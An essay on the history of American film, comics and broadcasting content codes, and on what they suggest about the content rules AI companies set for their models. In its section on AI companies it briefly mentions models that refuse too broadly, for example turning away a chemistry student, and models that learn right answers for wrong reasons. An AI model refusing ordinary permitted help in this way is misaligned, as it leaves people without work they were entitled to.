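# How commercial content codes in film, comics and broadcasting changed over time, and what they suggest about AI companies' content rules

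## Three American media codes and the rules AI companies set for their models

A content code is a set of written rules that an industry or company adopts for what its products may show or say. American film studios, comic-book publishers and broadcasters each policed themselves under such a code for decades, almost always without a law requiring it. Hollywood's Production Code ran from 1930 to 1968 and the Comics Code from 1954 to 2011. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) kept codes for radio from 1928 and for television from 1952, and dropped them in the early 1980s. Companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write broadly similar rules for what their models may say.

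Did the three older codes keep to the commercial purpose their industries adopted them for, or did they come to control which political views reached the public? How much can their history help us predict what will happen to the rules AI companies set?

### Film: the Production Code

Hollywood's trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (MPPDA), was founded in 1922. Most people called it the Hays Office, after its president, Will Hays. Its members' films faced government censorship boards in seven states and many towns, and more than 60 percent of domestic sales came from places where a board could cut or ban a film, according to the film historian Richard Maltby in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. In 1927 the MPPDA gave producers a list, known as the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", of what state and foreign censors usually removed. The Production Code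 followed on 31 March 1930. Its three general principles came largely from Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest. Under these principles, a film could not lower its audience's moral standards, had to present "correct standards of life", and could not ridicule the law or create sympathy for breaking it.

The Production Code followed its principles with itemised rules on crime, sex, profanity, costume, dancing, religion and "national feelings", the last of which required respect for the flag and fair treatment of other nations. The MPPDA kept amending these rules. The dated text in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)* shows that films could not depict illegal drug traffic at all until 1946, could depict it under conditions until 1951, were forbidden to do so again until 1956, and could then depict it within a list of limits.

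Enforcement of the Code was weak for its first four years. An MPPDA office read the studios' scripts, but submitting them was voluntary until September 1931, and a jury of the studios' own production heads heard disputes. In the summer of 1934, during a Catholic boycott campaign, the MPPDA's board abolished the jury, renamed the office the Production Code Administration (PCA), and put Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist already on the staff, in charge. Each film that passed now got a certificate, which appeared on every print. This was the film industry's seal, the mark that a product had met its industry's code. The member companies agreed not to distribute or release a film without a certificate.

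By the 1940s the review had four stages, according to the *Year book of motion pictures* (1947): the original story or play, the finished script, consultation during shooting if a scene caused trouble, and the completed picture. *His Girl Friday*, Howard Hawks's newspaper comedy for Columbia, had a routine review. On 24 August 1939 Breen wrote to Harry Cohn of Columbia that the draft script was broadly acceptable, but he wanted the studio to remove the word "lousy" and any suggestion that one character was a prostitute. He added that the British board would probably not approve an insane character, and that censors in places without capital punishment tended to cut gallows scenes, so the studio should shoot an alternative to those. In a separate letter he warned that the story might offend newspapermen. That warning had no basis in the written Code, and the MPPDA called such advice "industry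 policy".

Five days later Breen met Hawks and the producer Sam Briskin, and they settled everything. The condemned man would be "a confused soul" instead of a lunatic, and the drunken reporters would be cut.

Up to this point the PCA had given studios only advice. It commented on scripts within seventy-two hours, often in thunderous language, but could not reject them. Maltby describes writers who left in lines they expected to lose to have something to trade. The PCA could enforce its objections only at the last stage. Under the rules that Film Daily (1945) printed, a studio had to submit every picture before the negative went to the laboratory for printing. The PCA specified each violation in writing, and the studio could not release the film until it had made the changes. A producer could appeal to the MPPDA's board of directors, whose decision was final. This review gave producers good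 reason to take the PCA's advice on scripts, because rewriting a line costs much less than reshooting a scene.

The industry insisted that all this was voluntary. In a foreword added to the Code in December 1944, the association declared that "no one is compelled" to follow it, but also reported that every major company and ninety-nine percent of the others used the PCA. The U.S. Senate's *Juvenile Delinquency* records an industry witness's 1955 testimony that anybody in the world could submit a picture on the same terms as Metro or Paramount, and that each applicant paid a fee per film. The Online Archive of California's *Motion Picture Association of America Production Code Administration records* counts more than 19,500 film properties covered by the PCA's surviving files.

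Both statements in the foreword can be true because the studios that adopted the Code also owned distribution networks and theatres. The pledge covered any film released through a member's distribution network, whoever had made it. The major studios had also been buying theatres, and their first-run houses, which showed films before other theatres did, took 70 percent of revenues. An independent producer could lawfully release a film without a certificate, but only through other distributors and theatres. A business is a gatekeeper if its refusal to carry a product keeps that product from most of its audience, and in film the gatekeepers were the same companies that had adopted the Code. In 1934 the board also agreed to a $25,000 fine for violations. Maltby calls the fine window dressing, since trying to collect it would probably have broken the antitrust laws, and the MPPDA never tried.

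### Comics: the Comics Code

According to History Matters, comic-book publishers first tried a code in 1948, but only a third of them subscribed. They had a stronger reason to agree in the spring of 1954, when the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which attacked comics as a cause of delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the industry. In September the publishers announced a new trade body, the Comics Magazine Association of America (CMAA). It adopted the Comics Code on 26 October 1954, according to the U.S. Senate's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency*.

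The new code's 41 provisions covered crime and horror, which had caused the trouble, as well as sex, slang and respect for parents and government. Amy Kiste Nyberg, a historian of the Code, writes that a comic received the seal only if it suited the youngest readers. Reviewers had to approve each comic before publication. The first administrator, a former New York magistrate named Charles F. Murphy, soon announced that his staff had ordered changes to 5,656 drawings, a quarter of them to reduce the curves of women's figures, according to Time's *The Dior Horror Look*. A press photograph in Crisis of Innocence's *Comics Code Authority* shows him with a sample order to "delete distortion in face."

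The Code office could read comics very closely, as it did with a page from Marvel's *Nick Fury, Agent of S.H.I.E.L.D.* no. 2 (July 1968). Jim Steranko had drawn a nearly wordless sequence in which Fury spends a romantic evening with a fellow agent. Richard J. Arndt, in the comics history magazine *Alter Ego* (2011), records three objections from the office: the woman's cleavage in the first panel, a telephone off its hook, and the couple's embrace in the last panel. The artist John Romita whited out the cleavage and put the receiver back. The embrace had to be replaced, but the issue was due at the printer's too soon to send the page back to Steranko in Pennsylvania. The associate editor, Roy Thomas, instead copied a holstered gun from the first panel and pasted it into the last. The printed ending was more suggestive than the one the reviewers had refused, and Steranko rang to congratulate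 Thomas on the joke, which Thomas had not consciously intended.

Publishers put up with this because the wholesalers, which delivered comics and other magazines to newsstands and shops, agreed to handle only comics with the seal. Nyberg names two exceptions, Dell Comics and Classics Illustrated, which the wholesalers carried without the seal.

William Gaines of EC Comics, the best-known horror publisher, at first refused to join the CMAA. On 14 September 1954 he called a press conference to announce that he had voluntarily cancelled his horror and crime titles, at a loss of $250,000 a year, according to *Operation Clean Up* (2013). He planned to sell cleaner replacements without review, but wholesalers would not take them, so he gave in and joined. He resigned on 25 October 1955 after a quarrel over a rejected story, closed his comic-book line and turned to *Mad*, which as a magazine fell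 outside the Code. Several smaller companies folded in the same years, though Nyberg warns against blaming the Code alone, because distribution was also in trouble and readers were leaving for television.

A third of publishers signed up to the earlier comics code, which lacked the wholesalers' support, while almost all signed up to the 1954 code, which had it. This suggests that the wholesalers' support increased participation, but publishers in 1954 also faced a Senate inquiry, which alone might have led many of them to join.

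### Broadcasting: the NAB codes and the networks' own editors

The broadcasters' rules had a longer and less consistent history. Mark MacCarthy recounts in *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (1995) that the NAB issued its first radio code in January 1928 and a fuller one in 1929, and that stations largely ignored both. From 1933 to 1935 a broadcasting code had the force of federal law under Franklin Roosevelt's industrial recovery programme, until the Supreme Court struck the programme down. In 1939 the NAB issued a code with an enforcement committee, but by 1945 it was calling its rules only a guide.

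*The Television Code* (1952) of the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, as the NAB was then called, took effect on 1 March 1952. Much of it resembled the film code, including its bans on profanity and the attractive presentation of illicit sex, and its demand for respect for marriage and the police. Unlike the film and comics codes, it also asked for factual and unbiased news, told stations to seek out programmes on controversial public issues and represent opposing sides fairly, and suggested limits on advertising, such as three minutes in a half-hour entertainment programme at peak time. Stations that subscribed could display the Seal of Good Practice on screen. More than 67 percent of television stations subscribed, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Standards and Practices*.

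The network reviewed a programme first, long before the NAB heard of it. NBC had its own detailed code by 1934. In the early 1950s, fourteen people in its New York office and smaller groups in other cities read scripts and watched films before broadcast, including commercials. Radio Age's *They Keep the Standards High* describes their work favourably, as one should expect from the house magazine of NBC's parent company. Stockton Helffrich, who headed the unit, said he preferred helping producers to stopping them, but he had the power to do both. Radio Age reported later in the decade that he had cut a ninety-second sequence of a Caesarean operation from the medical drama *Medic* as "pointless realism", despite the producers' loud protests. By 1985, the equivalent department at one of the big networks had at least eighty staff, who checked every episode both as a script and as recorded.

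If someone complained to the NAB about an episode after it aired, a slower procedure began. The complaint went to the Television Code Review Board, five people from NAB member stations. The board could ask the station for the script or a recording, and it could bring charges before the NAB's television directors. The station learned of the charges by registered mail and had ten days to answer and claim a hearing with evidence and oral argument. The directors could punish the station only if two-thirds of them found a "continuing, willful or gross violation". The station could then lose its subscription, its seal, or both, but it could go on broadcasting as before.

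In practice the board tended to express opinions. After a Senate subcommittee attacked the violence in films that stations were showing to children, the board watched five of the films. Variety (1954) reported that the board "expresses doubt" whether portions of certain films were wholly within the spirit of the Code.

The NAB tightened the arrangement in 1962, when it set up a permanent Code Authority for radio and television and made the Review Board an appeals body. In June of that year, NBC told its affiliates that it was sending the Code offices detailed information about programmes in advance, and that its editors and the NAB's staff now consulted daily (*N.B.C trade releases*, 1962). From then on, the NAB could object to a programme while it was still in production.

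### How strongly each code bound

The fairest way to compare the codes is by how much of its audience a product lost without the seal. That loss was greatest under the Production Code after 1934, because the companies that had promised to withhold uncertified films made and distributed the leading pictures and owned the theatres where most of the money came in.

The Comics Code ranks a close second. In 1955 the wholesalers' refusal blocked an ordinary publisher as completely as anything in film did, and Gaines held out against it only briefly. But the barrier had gaps that film's did not. Two publishers sold comics without the seal throughout, and any publisher who switched to the magazine format avoided review entirely.

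The NAB codes were the weakest. Just under a third of television stations did not subscribe, and a station that lost its seal could go on broadcasting the same programmes. In a 1982 antitrust case about the advertising limits, however, a federal court treated the code as a contractual obligation, partly because a suspended station stood to lose advertising. Still, the networks' own departments did most of the cutting that shaped American television, and an editor there, such as Helffrich, could make cuts without a hearing or a two-thirds vote.

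### How an AI company restricts what its models say

An AI company controls its product at several points, and only some of them involve a published text.

One text is the usage policy, the rules for customers on what they may do with the company's models. A customer who breaks it risks losing access, whether or not the model produced what they asked for.

A second text, the model specification, sets out how the company wants its model to behave and what the model should decline to do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its first Model Spec in 2024 and explained how it works in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company names three goals for the document: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain its own "license to operate". Some of the rules are hard rules, which neither users nor business customers can override. These mostly forbid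 help with catastrophic or physical harm and with breaking the law. Other rules are defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. For example, a hard rule requires the model to refuse to help build a bomb, but the rule against abuse is a default, so the model should generally agree to insult a user who asks to be roasted. OpenAI also treats some reluctance as a fault. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and starting the reply by demanding an ethical justification counts as a violation.

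Neither text has any effect unless the company trains the model to follow it. A language model first learns from an enormous body of writing, after which it can continue almost any text, including harmful ones. Developers then train it further on sample requests. They show it good answers, or let it produce several and reward the ones that human graders or other models judge to fit the rules. When the rules prohibit a request, the rewarded answer is a refusal of all or part of the task. OpenAI also uses a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Training produces a tendency, spread across billions of numerical parameters, that carries over to requests no one wrote down in advance. The model may apply it too broadly and refuse to help a chemistry student, or fail to apply it to a request that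 the rules prohibit.

Separate filters catch some of what training misses. These programs, often smaller models, check the user's message before it reaches the main model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and block or flag what looks forbidden.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a bomb. The request breaches the usage policy, and an input filter may stop it. If the request gets through, training should make the model refuse, and if that fails, an output filter may catch the instructions as they appear. The company may review the account afterwards. All of this can take seconds, and no one has to read the exchange as it happens, whereas settling just the script of *His Girl Friday* took a letter and a meeting.

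AI rules differ from the older codes in two further ways. First, each AI company writes its own. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Second, no common office approves every company's answers or issues a shared seal. A request that one company's model refuses may get a full answer from another's.

The other difference is that a model's behaviour can change while every published rule stays the same. Something like this happened in film. The Code's wording barely changed in early 1933, but a studio official noticed that "it is recommended" had become "it is inadmissible" in the letters. In that case a person had decided to be stricter, and the studio could see the change in the letters. A company can retrain a model or adjust a filter without changing its public documents, and some changes are accidental.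 OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, that no training covers every situation, and that a model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. OpenAI also usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months away, so the text can be ahead of the product. To track the gap, the company released a set of test scenarios, along with its explanation, that compare its models' behaviour with the Model Spec.

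## What makes a content restriction commercial

A content restriction is commercial if a company adopts it mainly to protect its revenue, reputation or legal position, and not because a law requires it. The definition includes "mainly" because companies seldom have only one reason for a rule.

Restrictions that aren't commercial can look the same on paper. Some may be required by law. For example, Baidu and DeepSeek, both Chinese AI companies, forbid users to generate content "subverting state power", wording that comes from the Chinese government's safety requirements, as Klyman points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). In other cases, the people behind the rule may believe that the content is morally wrong, whether or not anyone complains about it, or they may want to prevent deaths and injuries, for example by stopping a model from explaining how to make a pathogen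 spread more easily.

One way to tell whether a content restriction is commercial is to ask whether the company would drop it if it reduced sales and no outsider objected to dropping it. Outsiders include customers, campaigners, business partners, officials and anyone who might sue. If the company would still keep the rule, its reason is probably moral or a concern about physical harm. This test only works for rules that no law requires, since a company that drops a legally required rule breaks the law whatever its motives are.

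No one can run this experiment, because somebody nearly always objects. The best substitute evidence comes from times when a rule became expensive and from what executives told each other in private. The test applies to whoever can drop the rule, so a rule that a priest drafts out of conviction is commercial if a board of directors adopts it to save money. The priest's beliefs may still affect how the rule works.

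### What the studios wanted from a code, 1922 to 1932

Hollywood's studios had good reason to fear outside censorship. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that films were "a business, pure and simple", which left them without constitutional protection against censors. After a run of Hollywood scandals in 1921, 22 state legislatures considered censorship bills in 1922, according to Digital History's *Film Censorship*. That year the studios founded the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (MPPDA) and hired Will Hays from President Harding's cabinet to run it.

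Lennig and Maltby attribute this to different motives, both commercial. Lennig's *A History of Censorship of the American Film* presents it as an attempt to head off more censorship boards. Maltby thinks the founders worried more about antitrust law. A few companies were gaining control of production and distribution, and they did not want Congress or the courts to break up that control.

The 1927 "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" are the easiest restrictions to classify as commercial. A committee under Irving Thalberg, who ran production at MGM, compiled this list of the censors' usual cuts. It banned eleven subjects, including profanity, the drug trade, childbirth scenes and sexual relationships between black and white people, and called for care with twenty-five more. Hays reasoned that outside bodies would impose these standards anyway, so the studios might as well accept them and keep control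 of production. Jason Joy, who administered the list, told producers they would save money by not filming scenes they could never use.

The law required the cuts only in places that had a censor. Most states had no censorship board, but the list applied to members' films wherever they played. The studios therefore went beyond the law, probably because one version of a film cost less than several. Sound increased the saving, because any cut in an early sound print threw the dialogue out of step with the picture, a problem local censors didn't cause when they cut silent films. Studios also considered foreign markets, and Hollywood's married couples slept in single beds because the British censors required it.

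The industry adopted the list at a trade practice conference in New York in October 1927, according to the International Review of Educational Cinematography (1929). Exhibitors Herald's *Commission Studies 'Six Points'* (1927) reported that a few days later the Federal Trade Commission was considering whether to endorse six points agreed at the conference, which would have made them binding on the whole trade.

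The 1930 Code is harder to classify, because two men with opposite aims wrote drafts of it. Thalberg argued that commercial films existed only to entertain. Daniel Lord, the Jesuit, thought they could become "the greatest natural force for the improvement of mankind". His reasoning, which Digital History reprints, has little to do with sales. He wanted stricter limits on films than on books because films reach children and adults, the law-abiding and the criminal, together. He asked for more care with sins that attract people, such as adultery and daring robberies, than with sins that repel them, such as cruelty. He was also open to franker films in special theatres for adults.

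The MPPDA had a practical reason to listen to Lord. Its general counsel, Charles Pettijohn, wanted Chicago to repeal its censorship ordinance and sought the support of the city's Catholic archbishop, Cardinal George Mundelein. Martin Quigley, a Catholic who published a film trade paper, became involved in that effort and recruited Lord. The MPPDA published Lord's general principles but left out his moral reasons, and both sides agreed to keep the Catholic role secret.

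Two years later the Code began to cost money, and one executive came close to answering the test directly. Audiences had shrunk in the Depression, and provocative films in big-city theatres brought the quickest returns. When Hays complained about "sex pictures" in August 1932, Joe Schenck told him that the people still buying tickets were "not interested in namby-pamby subjects." Schenck said producers would abandon the Code if the MPPDA tried to make them obey it in spirit and letter, even if every state then set up a censor.

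Schenck may have been bluffing, since the studios never abandoned the Code. But their films at the time fit what he said. Joy reported in September that of 111 pictures in production, 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex. Paramount's new head of production had decided to be "as daring as possible", and the studio signed Mae West.

### The Legion of Decency and the summer of 1934

The objections got much louder over the next two years. By the end of 1932, nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation of films. In 1933 a popular book, *Our Movie Made Children*, used research on young filmgoers to argue that films led them into crime and sex, although the researchers had found that films mostly reinforced familiar values. In November the Catholic bishops set up a committee on films, which announced the Legion of Decency the following April.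 The Legion's members signed a pledge to avoid indecent films. Variety thought the campaign could count on half of the country's 20 million Catholics, according to the film historian Thomas Doherty in Reason's *A Code Is Born*.

The only large boycott took place in Philadelphia, and the choice of city was deliberate. In March, Breen had planned for the bishops to threaten boycotts in cities where a major company owned many theatres. Warner Bros., the last studio resisting him, owned many in Philadelphia. The city's cardinal told Catholics to avoid all films, decent or not, and receipts reportedly fell by 40 percent. The fall is evidence of how much an organised church could cost a theatre owner, though it is poor evidence of how many people disliked the films.

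On 13 June the MPPDA's board set up the PCA under Breen. Harry Warner wired his studio that anyone, including his own brother, who refused to make a change Breen wanted would be fired. The bishops' one further condition was the $25,000 fine, which the board accepted on 3 July. The MPPDA never collected it, so agreeing cost the studios nothing and is weak evidence of their motives. Warner's telegram is better evidence, because his company had resisted the Code while that was profitable and gave in after the boycott hit its theatres.

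Hays later said that the studios had slid into vice during the Depression and that Breen and the Legion had saved them. The writer Raymond Moley said the same in an admiring book about the Hays Office. This account suited the industry, which wanted the public to see a clean break between the old films and the new ones.

Maltby (2003) argues in *More Sinned Against than Sinning* that the real danger to the studios was a law against block booking, the practice of making theatres take a studio's films as a package. Independent theatre owners complained that block booking forced them to show "sex-smut", and much of the Protestant press had taken up their cause. Cleaning up their films was much less risky for the studios than giving up their trade practices, so they made public concessions on morals, and the calls for deeper reform died down for a while.

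The terms of the settlement fit this reading. The Catholic organisers kept block booking out of their campaign and said they had no wish to run the industry's business for it. The studios made only one narrow concession on trade, which let theatres cancel films released before 15 July if they drew a genuine moral protest. Many people mistook this for a suspension of block booking, and the concession got more favourable press than the creation of the PCA.

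But the boycott and the prospect of federal control under Roosevelt's recovery programme were more immediate reasons for the studios to settle, and Doherty gives these the most weight. The antitrust motive was probably real but only part of the explanation. The protection did not last, since the Justice Department sued the major studios in July 1938.

The two historians also disagree about how much changed in July 1934. Maltby calls the changes mainly cosmetic, and counts at least three earlier occasions since 1931 when the MPPDA had tightened its practice. Doherty emphasises how weak Breen had been only months before. Breen wanted MGM to cut the bedroom scenes from *Queen Christina*, but a jury of producers overruled him, and the film was already playing in New York by the time they decided. After July there was no such jury. Doherty is more convincing on this point, but in both accounts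 the studios acted for commercial reasons.

Breen and his Catholic allies did not support the Code for commercial reasons. Breen complained in private that nobody in Hollywood took it seriously, and he despised the producers for respecting only money. His letters were also virulently anti-Semitic, so his convictions included a good deal of prejudice. Lord objected in 1931 to films about divorce and free love "no matter how delicate or clean the treatment". Neither man seems likely to have dropped the rules to sell more tickets.

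In the official story, the rescuers came from outside the film industry, but Breen was working for its trade association, the MPPDA, when he helped write the archbishop's speech that launched the campaign. He then sent studio heads almost daily bulletins about how serious the campaign had become. Maltby thinks Hays knowingly used Breen and Quigley to get the enforcement he wanted without risking his own position.

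Maltby's economic account explains why the studios gave way better than it explains what they agreed to. Satisfying censors did not require a code based on natural law or an administrator who believed in it. The studios accepted both because they needed the church's approval. They had adopted a commercial restriction, but its administrator could take it further than their interests required, as he later did with political films.

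After 1934 the test is much harder to apply to film, because clean pictures were selling. RKO's *Little Women*, released in November 1933, was one of the year's biggest successes, and Shirley Temple led the box office from 1934 to 1938. When a studio makes money by obeying a moral rule, nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it would give up the moral reason or the commercial one first.

### Reading motives from AI companies' policies

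Historians know what Schenck told Hays because the MPPDA's papers survive. Outsiders have much less evidence about AI companies. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how models' refusals changed but could not establish whether a change came from a new policy, another system update or chance.

Klyman collected the published usage policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and listed 127 distinct restrictions. All 30 developers banned illegal content. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and harm to children, including sexual abuse material, in 21. Political content appeared in only nine, medical advice in eight and weapons in seven. Klyman concluded that developers adopt these policies to reduce legal and reputational risks. More of them banned misinformation than child abuse material, which he took as a sign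 that some were responding more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because Klyman counted only explicit mentions. A developer that bans everything illegal also bans child abuse material, even if its policy doesn't name it, but it has to name misinformation to ban it because most misinformation is legal.

Other details in the study support his conclusion better. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users to cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over how they used the model. Developers that publish their models' parameters can rarely enforce rules against individual users, yet they listed 24.5 prohibitions on average, compared with 20 for other developers. Klyman suggests that a rule may burden a developer less when the developer cannot enforce it, though he also notes that many of these developers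 copy a standard licence.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as of November 2025. Although the paper does not study motive, the differences it finds between companies are useful evidence about their motives.

### Five current rules

**Biological weapons.** Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids customers to design, make or acquire biological weapons, or to alter an agent so that it kills or spreads more easily. Its *Usage Policy* also mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. The program suggests that Anthropic's filters sometimes hinder legitimate biologists, so the rule probably costs the company some business. This is the clearest example of a rule against serious physical harm. But if a terrorist used a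 company's model to start an epidemic, the company's reputation would suffer too, so the test cannot separate concern about harm from concern about reputation.

Rules against sexual images of children, or of real people who have not consented, protect identifiable victims, and the law already forbids such images of children. Erotica for adults usually has no such victims, and companies' rules on it differ. Anthropic bans it, including "erotic chats", while OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no general ban. Davidson and colleagues found the same split a year earlier, when Google and DeepSeek also banned erotica and xAI, like OpenAI, had no general ban.

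Anthropic's ban on erotica probably loses it some customers. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), a study of app reviews, found that requests for looser limits on mature content were growing faster than requests for stricter ones. Anthropic may keep the ban on principle, or because it expects business customers to prefer a supplier that does not produce erotica. Its policy gives no separate reason for the ban, so either motive is possible.

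Neither company's usage policy bars ordinary questions about an election. OpenAI does ban political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use its tools for planning, translation and everyday writing, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). OpenAI is turning away paying work with this ban, and it may well be worried about elections as well as its own reputation.

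Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had replaced its blanket limits on political content with rules against deceptive or disruptive uses. A company that thought all political content harmful would not have done that, so the old limits look more like commercial caution. The narrower rules have a plausible public purpose, to stop people deceiving voters.

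In 2022 OpenAI barred users of its DALL-E image generator from making pictures of politicians, under a content policy that Grimm (2026) reprints in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*. The ban also covered harmless portraits and satire, which fear of embarrassing headlines can explain but harm to the people pictured cannot. OpenAI now forbids using anyone's likeness without consent in ways that could mislead people about what is authentic. Anthropic bans fabricated statements and endorsements from real candidates, though its impersonation rule allows clearly disclosed parody. These rules protect voters and the people imitated, but they also protect the companies from complaints and lawsuits.

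**Medical advice.** This rule is the most clearly commercial of the five, at least at OpenAI. In October 2025 the company published wording that barred using its tools for tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional was involved. After a rumour that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, said that the terms were not new and the model's behaviour had not changed, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air*. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, interprets the wording as an attempt to limit liability while the tools kept answering questions.

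When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Davidson and colleagues point out that its service terms still described the product as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI has since narrowed its rule on licensed advice so that it applies only to people who build or offer AI tools for others.

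Anthropic's version has more to do with safety. It requires a qualified person to review a diagnosis or a change of medication before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic has also launched a healthcare product, so it may have a commercial motive, but a mandatory review could catch a dangerous dose, which a disclaimer cannot.

OpenAI also gives a safety reason for a rule that protects its market. It bars customers from using its models' outputs to train competing models because, it argues, this can transfer capabilities without the accompanying safeguards. That risk is real, but in 2024 Klyman found that 16 of the 30 developers banned customers from using their models to build a competing service, a restriction any business might want. The scope of OpenAI's rule also counts against safety as the main motive. It covers only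 models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's own, so a customer could train a dangerous model that did not compete with OpenAI without breaking this rule.

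## The difference between barring a subject and controlling a viewpoint

A company can adopt a rule for purely commercial reasons and still tilt a political argument with it. A studio that feared losing sales over labour disputes might protect its revenue by refusing all films about strikes, or by refusing only those that sided with the strikers. The first policy is a subject rule, which bars or limits a topic whatever anyone says about it. The second is viewpoint control, which allows one position on a question while barring or hindering another.

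The distinction comes from American free-speech law. In 1974 the Supreme Court let the city of Shaker Heights, Ohio, refuse all political advertising on its public transport. That rule barred a subject and treated every candidate alike. In 1993 the Court ruled against a school district in New York State that opened its buildings to social and civic groups but turned away a church that wanted to show films about family life from a Christian standpoint. The Court found no sign that the district would have refused a secular film on the same subject, so it concluded that the district had excluded the church's viewpoint.

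This law binds governments, not companies. A comics publisher or an AI company may openly favour one side of a question, and people who object can rarely take it to court. Nyberg notes that there was little legal recourse against the comics industry's self-regulation. The distinction between barring a subject and controlling a viewpoint is still useful for describing what a company's rules do.

Some rules are hard to classify because their wording treats every side alike but their effect falls much more heavily on one. Suppose a town bans loudspeaker vans. The ban covers every party, but the local newspaper supports the mayor's party, while its opponents relied on the vans. American courts usually accept a neutral rule like this if its purpose has nothing to do with anyone's message. That standard is too lenient for judging a content code, because a company can learn that a neutral rule hurts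 one side and gladly keep it. A better test is whether the disadvantaged side had another way to reach a similar audience, and whether the rule's enforcers applied it to everyone it covered. If either answer is no, the rule hinders one position and counts as viewpoint control, however neutral its wording.

### What the Comics Code required stories to say

The 1954 Comics Code, reprinted in History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, had rules that barred subjects and rules that controlled viewpoint. It banned vampires, ghouls and werewolves, nudity in any form, and the words "horror" and "terror" in titles. These bans applied whatever view a story took of its subject, so a story that condemned vampires broke the Code just as one that admired them did.

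Other provisions governed what a story could imply about its subject. Comics could show policemen, judges and government officials, but never in a way that would "create disrespect for established authority". A writer could not make a sheriff corrupt, for example, if that might lower readers' opinion of sheriffs. Whether the police and courts deserved respect was a serious political question in 1954, especially for black Americans in the segregated South, and the Code allowed comics to answer only that they did.

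The rules on marriage worked the same way. Divorce could appear in a comic, but the story could not treat it as funny or desirable, and romance comics had to emphasise the sanctity of marriage. Every story about crime had to make crime look sordid and punish the criminal. The crime rules also controlled viewpoint, though this matters less politically because few people want to argue that crime is glamorous.

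The Comics Code covered politics from its first version, which included the rule about established authority. This differs from the drift that critics of content codes often fear, in which a code adopted to keep out gore or nudity gradually extends to politics through changes in its text, its enforcement or the informal advice given beside it.

The publishers also had a commercial reason to include the rule. The Senate subcommittee had warned them that if self-regulation failed, "other ways and means" would protect children. After that warning, they could expect to benefit from promising to respect government officials. The rule was therefore probably both a commercial restriction and viewpoint control.

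### The story about the black astronaut

The Code's wording shows what its administrator could forbid, but it is harder to establish what he actually forbade, as the best-known dispute over the Code illustrates. In 1953, before the Code existed, William Gaines's EC Comics published a science-fiction story called "Judgment Day". As the Library of Congress' *Science Fiction Takes on Civil Rights* summarises it, an astronaut from Earth visits a planet of robots to decide whether it may join a galactic empire. He turns it down because the robots segregate by colour, and the last panel reveals that he is black.

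EC wanted to reprint "Judgment Day" in *Incredible Science Fiction* no. 33, dated January–February 1956. According to the entertainment site Popverse, EC needed to replace another story that the Code office had rejected outright. The office also objected to "Judgment Day," and accounts of what happened next conflict.

Nyberg records three versions of the dispute. Gaines said in an interview that the office rejected a picture of the astronaut with sweat on his face because the Code prohibited ridicule of any race or religion, and that the administrator, Charles Murphy, backed down when Gaines threatened to sue. In the second version, EC never got approval and printed the story with the seal anyway. In the third, which came from EC's business manager, the office objected to the robots because Murphy supposedly believed on religious grounds that only humans could think.

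The Library of Congress gives an account close to the second version, in which Gaines reprinted a story that the office had rejected. In a 1996 book that Popverse quotes, Al Feldstein, who wrote the story, said Murphy had told him that the astronaut could not be black.

If Gaines was right, the office used a rule against racial ridicule to obstruct a story attacking racial segregation. If Feldstein was right, Murphy wanted to remove the detail on which the story's argument depended. The business manager's version does not involve race, but it would mean that Murphy was enforcing a religious belief that the Code did not mention. He could do so because a catch-all clause prohibited anything contrary to the Code's "spirit and intent" that the office considered a violation of good taste.

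Gaines, Feldstein and the business manager all worked for EC and had little reason to be fair to Murphy. The story also ran with its astronaut unchanged. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the office regularly suppressed arguments against segregation, but better evidence of how much depended on one administrator's reading of a vague rule.

### The 1989 version

By 1989 the Code had become much more relaxed about subjects, but it made more demands about attitudes. It permitted violence where the story needed it, and drug abuse as long as the abuser suffered for it (Comics Magazine Association of America, 1989). Comics were generally to show recognisable national, political, religious and ethnic groups "in a positive light", along with social groups including homosexuals, the homeless, the rich and the poor. The same applied to the government and all its agencies, including the FBI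 and the CIA, to American and foreign armed forces, and to foreign leaders. Heroes were to "reflect the prevailing social attitudes", which would seem to rule out heroes whose views were not yet widely shared.

The treatment of gay characters changed the most. The 1954 Code strictly prohibited "sex perversion", a phrase that then covered homosexuality, and any hint of it. The 1989 Code allowed gay characters but expected stories to portray gay people favourably. This rule about viewpoint replaced a ban on the subject. It gave writers more freedom, and most readers today would also prefer it. A code can therefore become less restrictive overall while controlling viewpoint on a subject it once banned.

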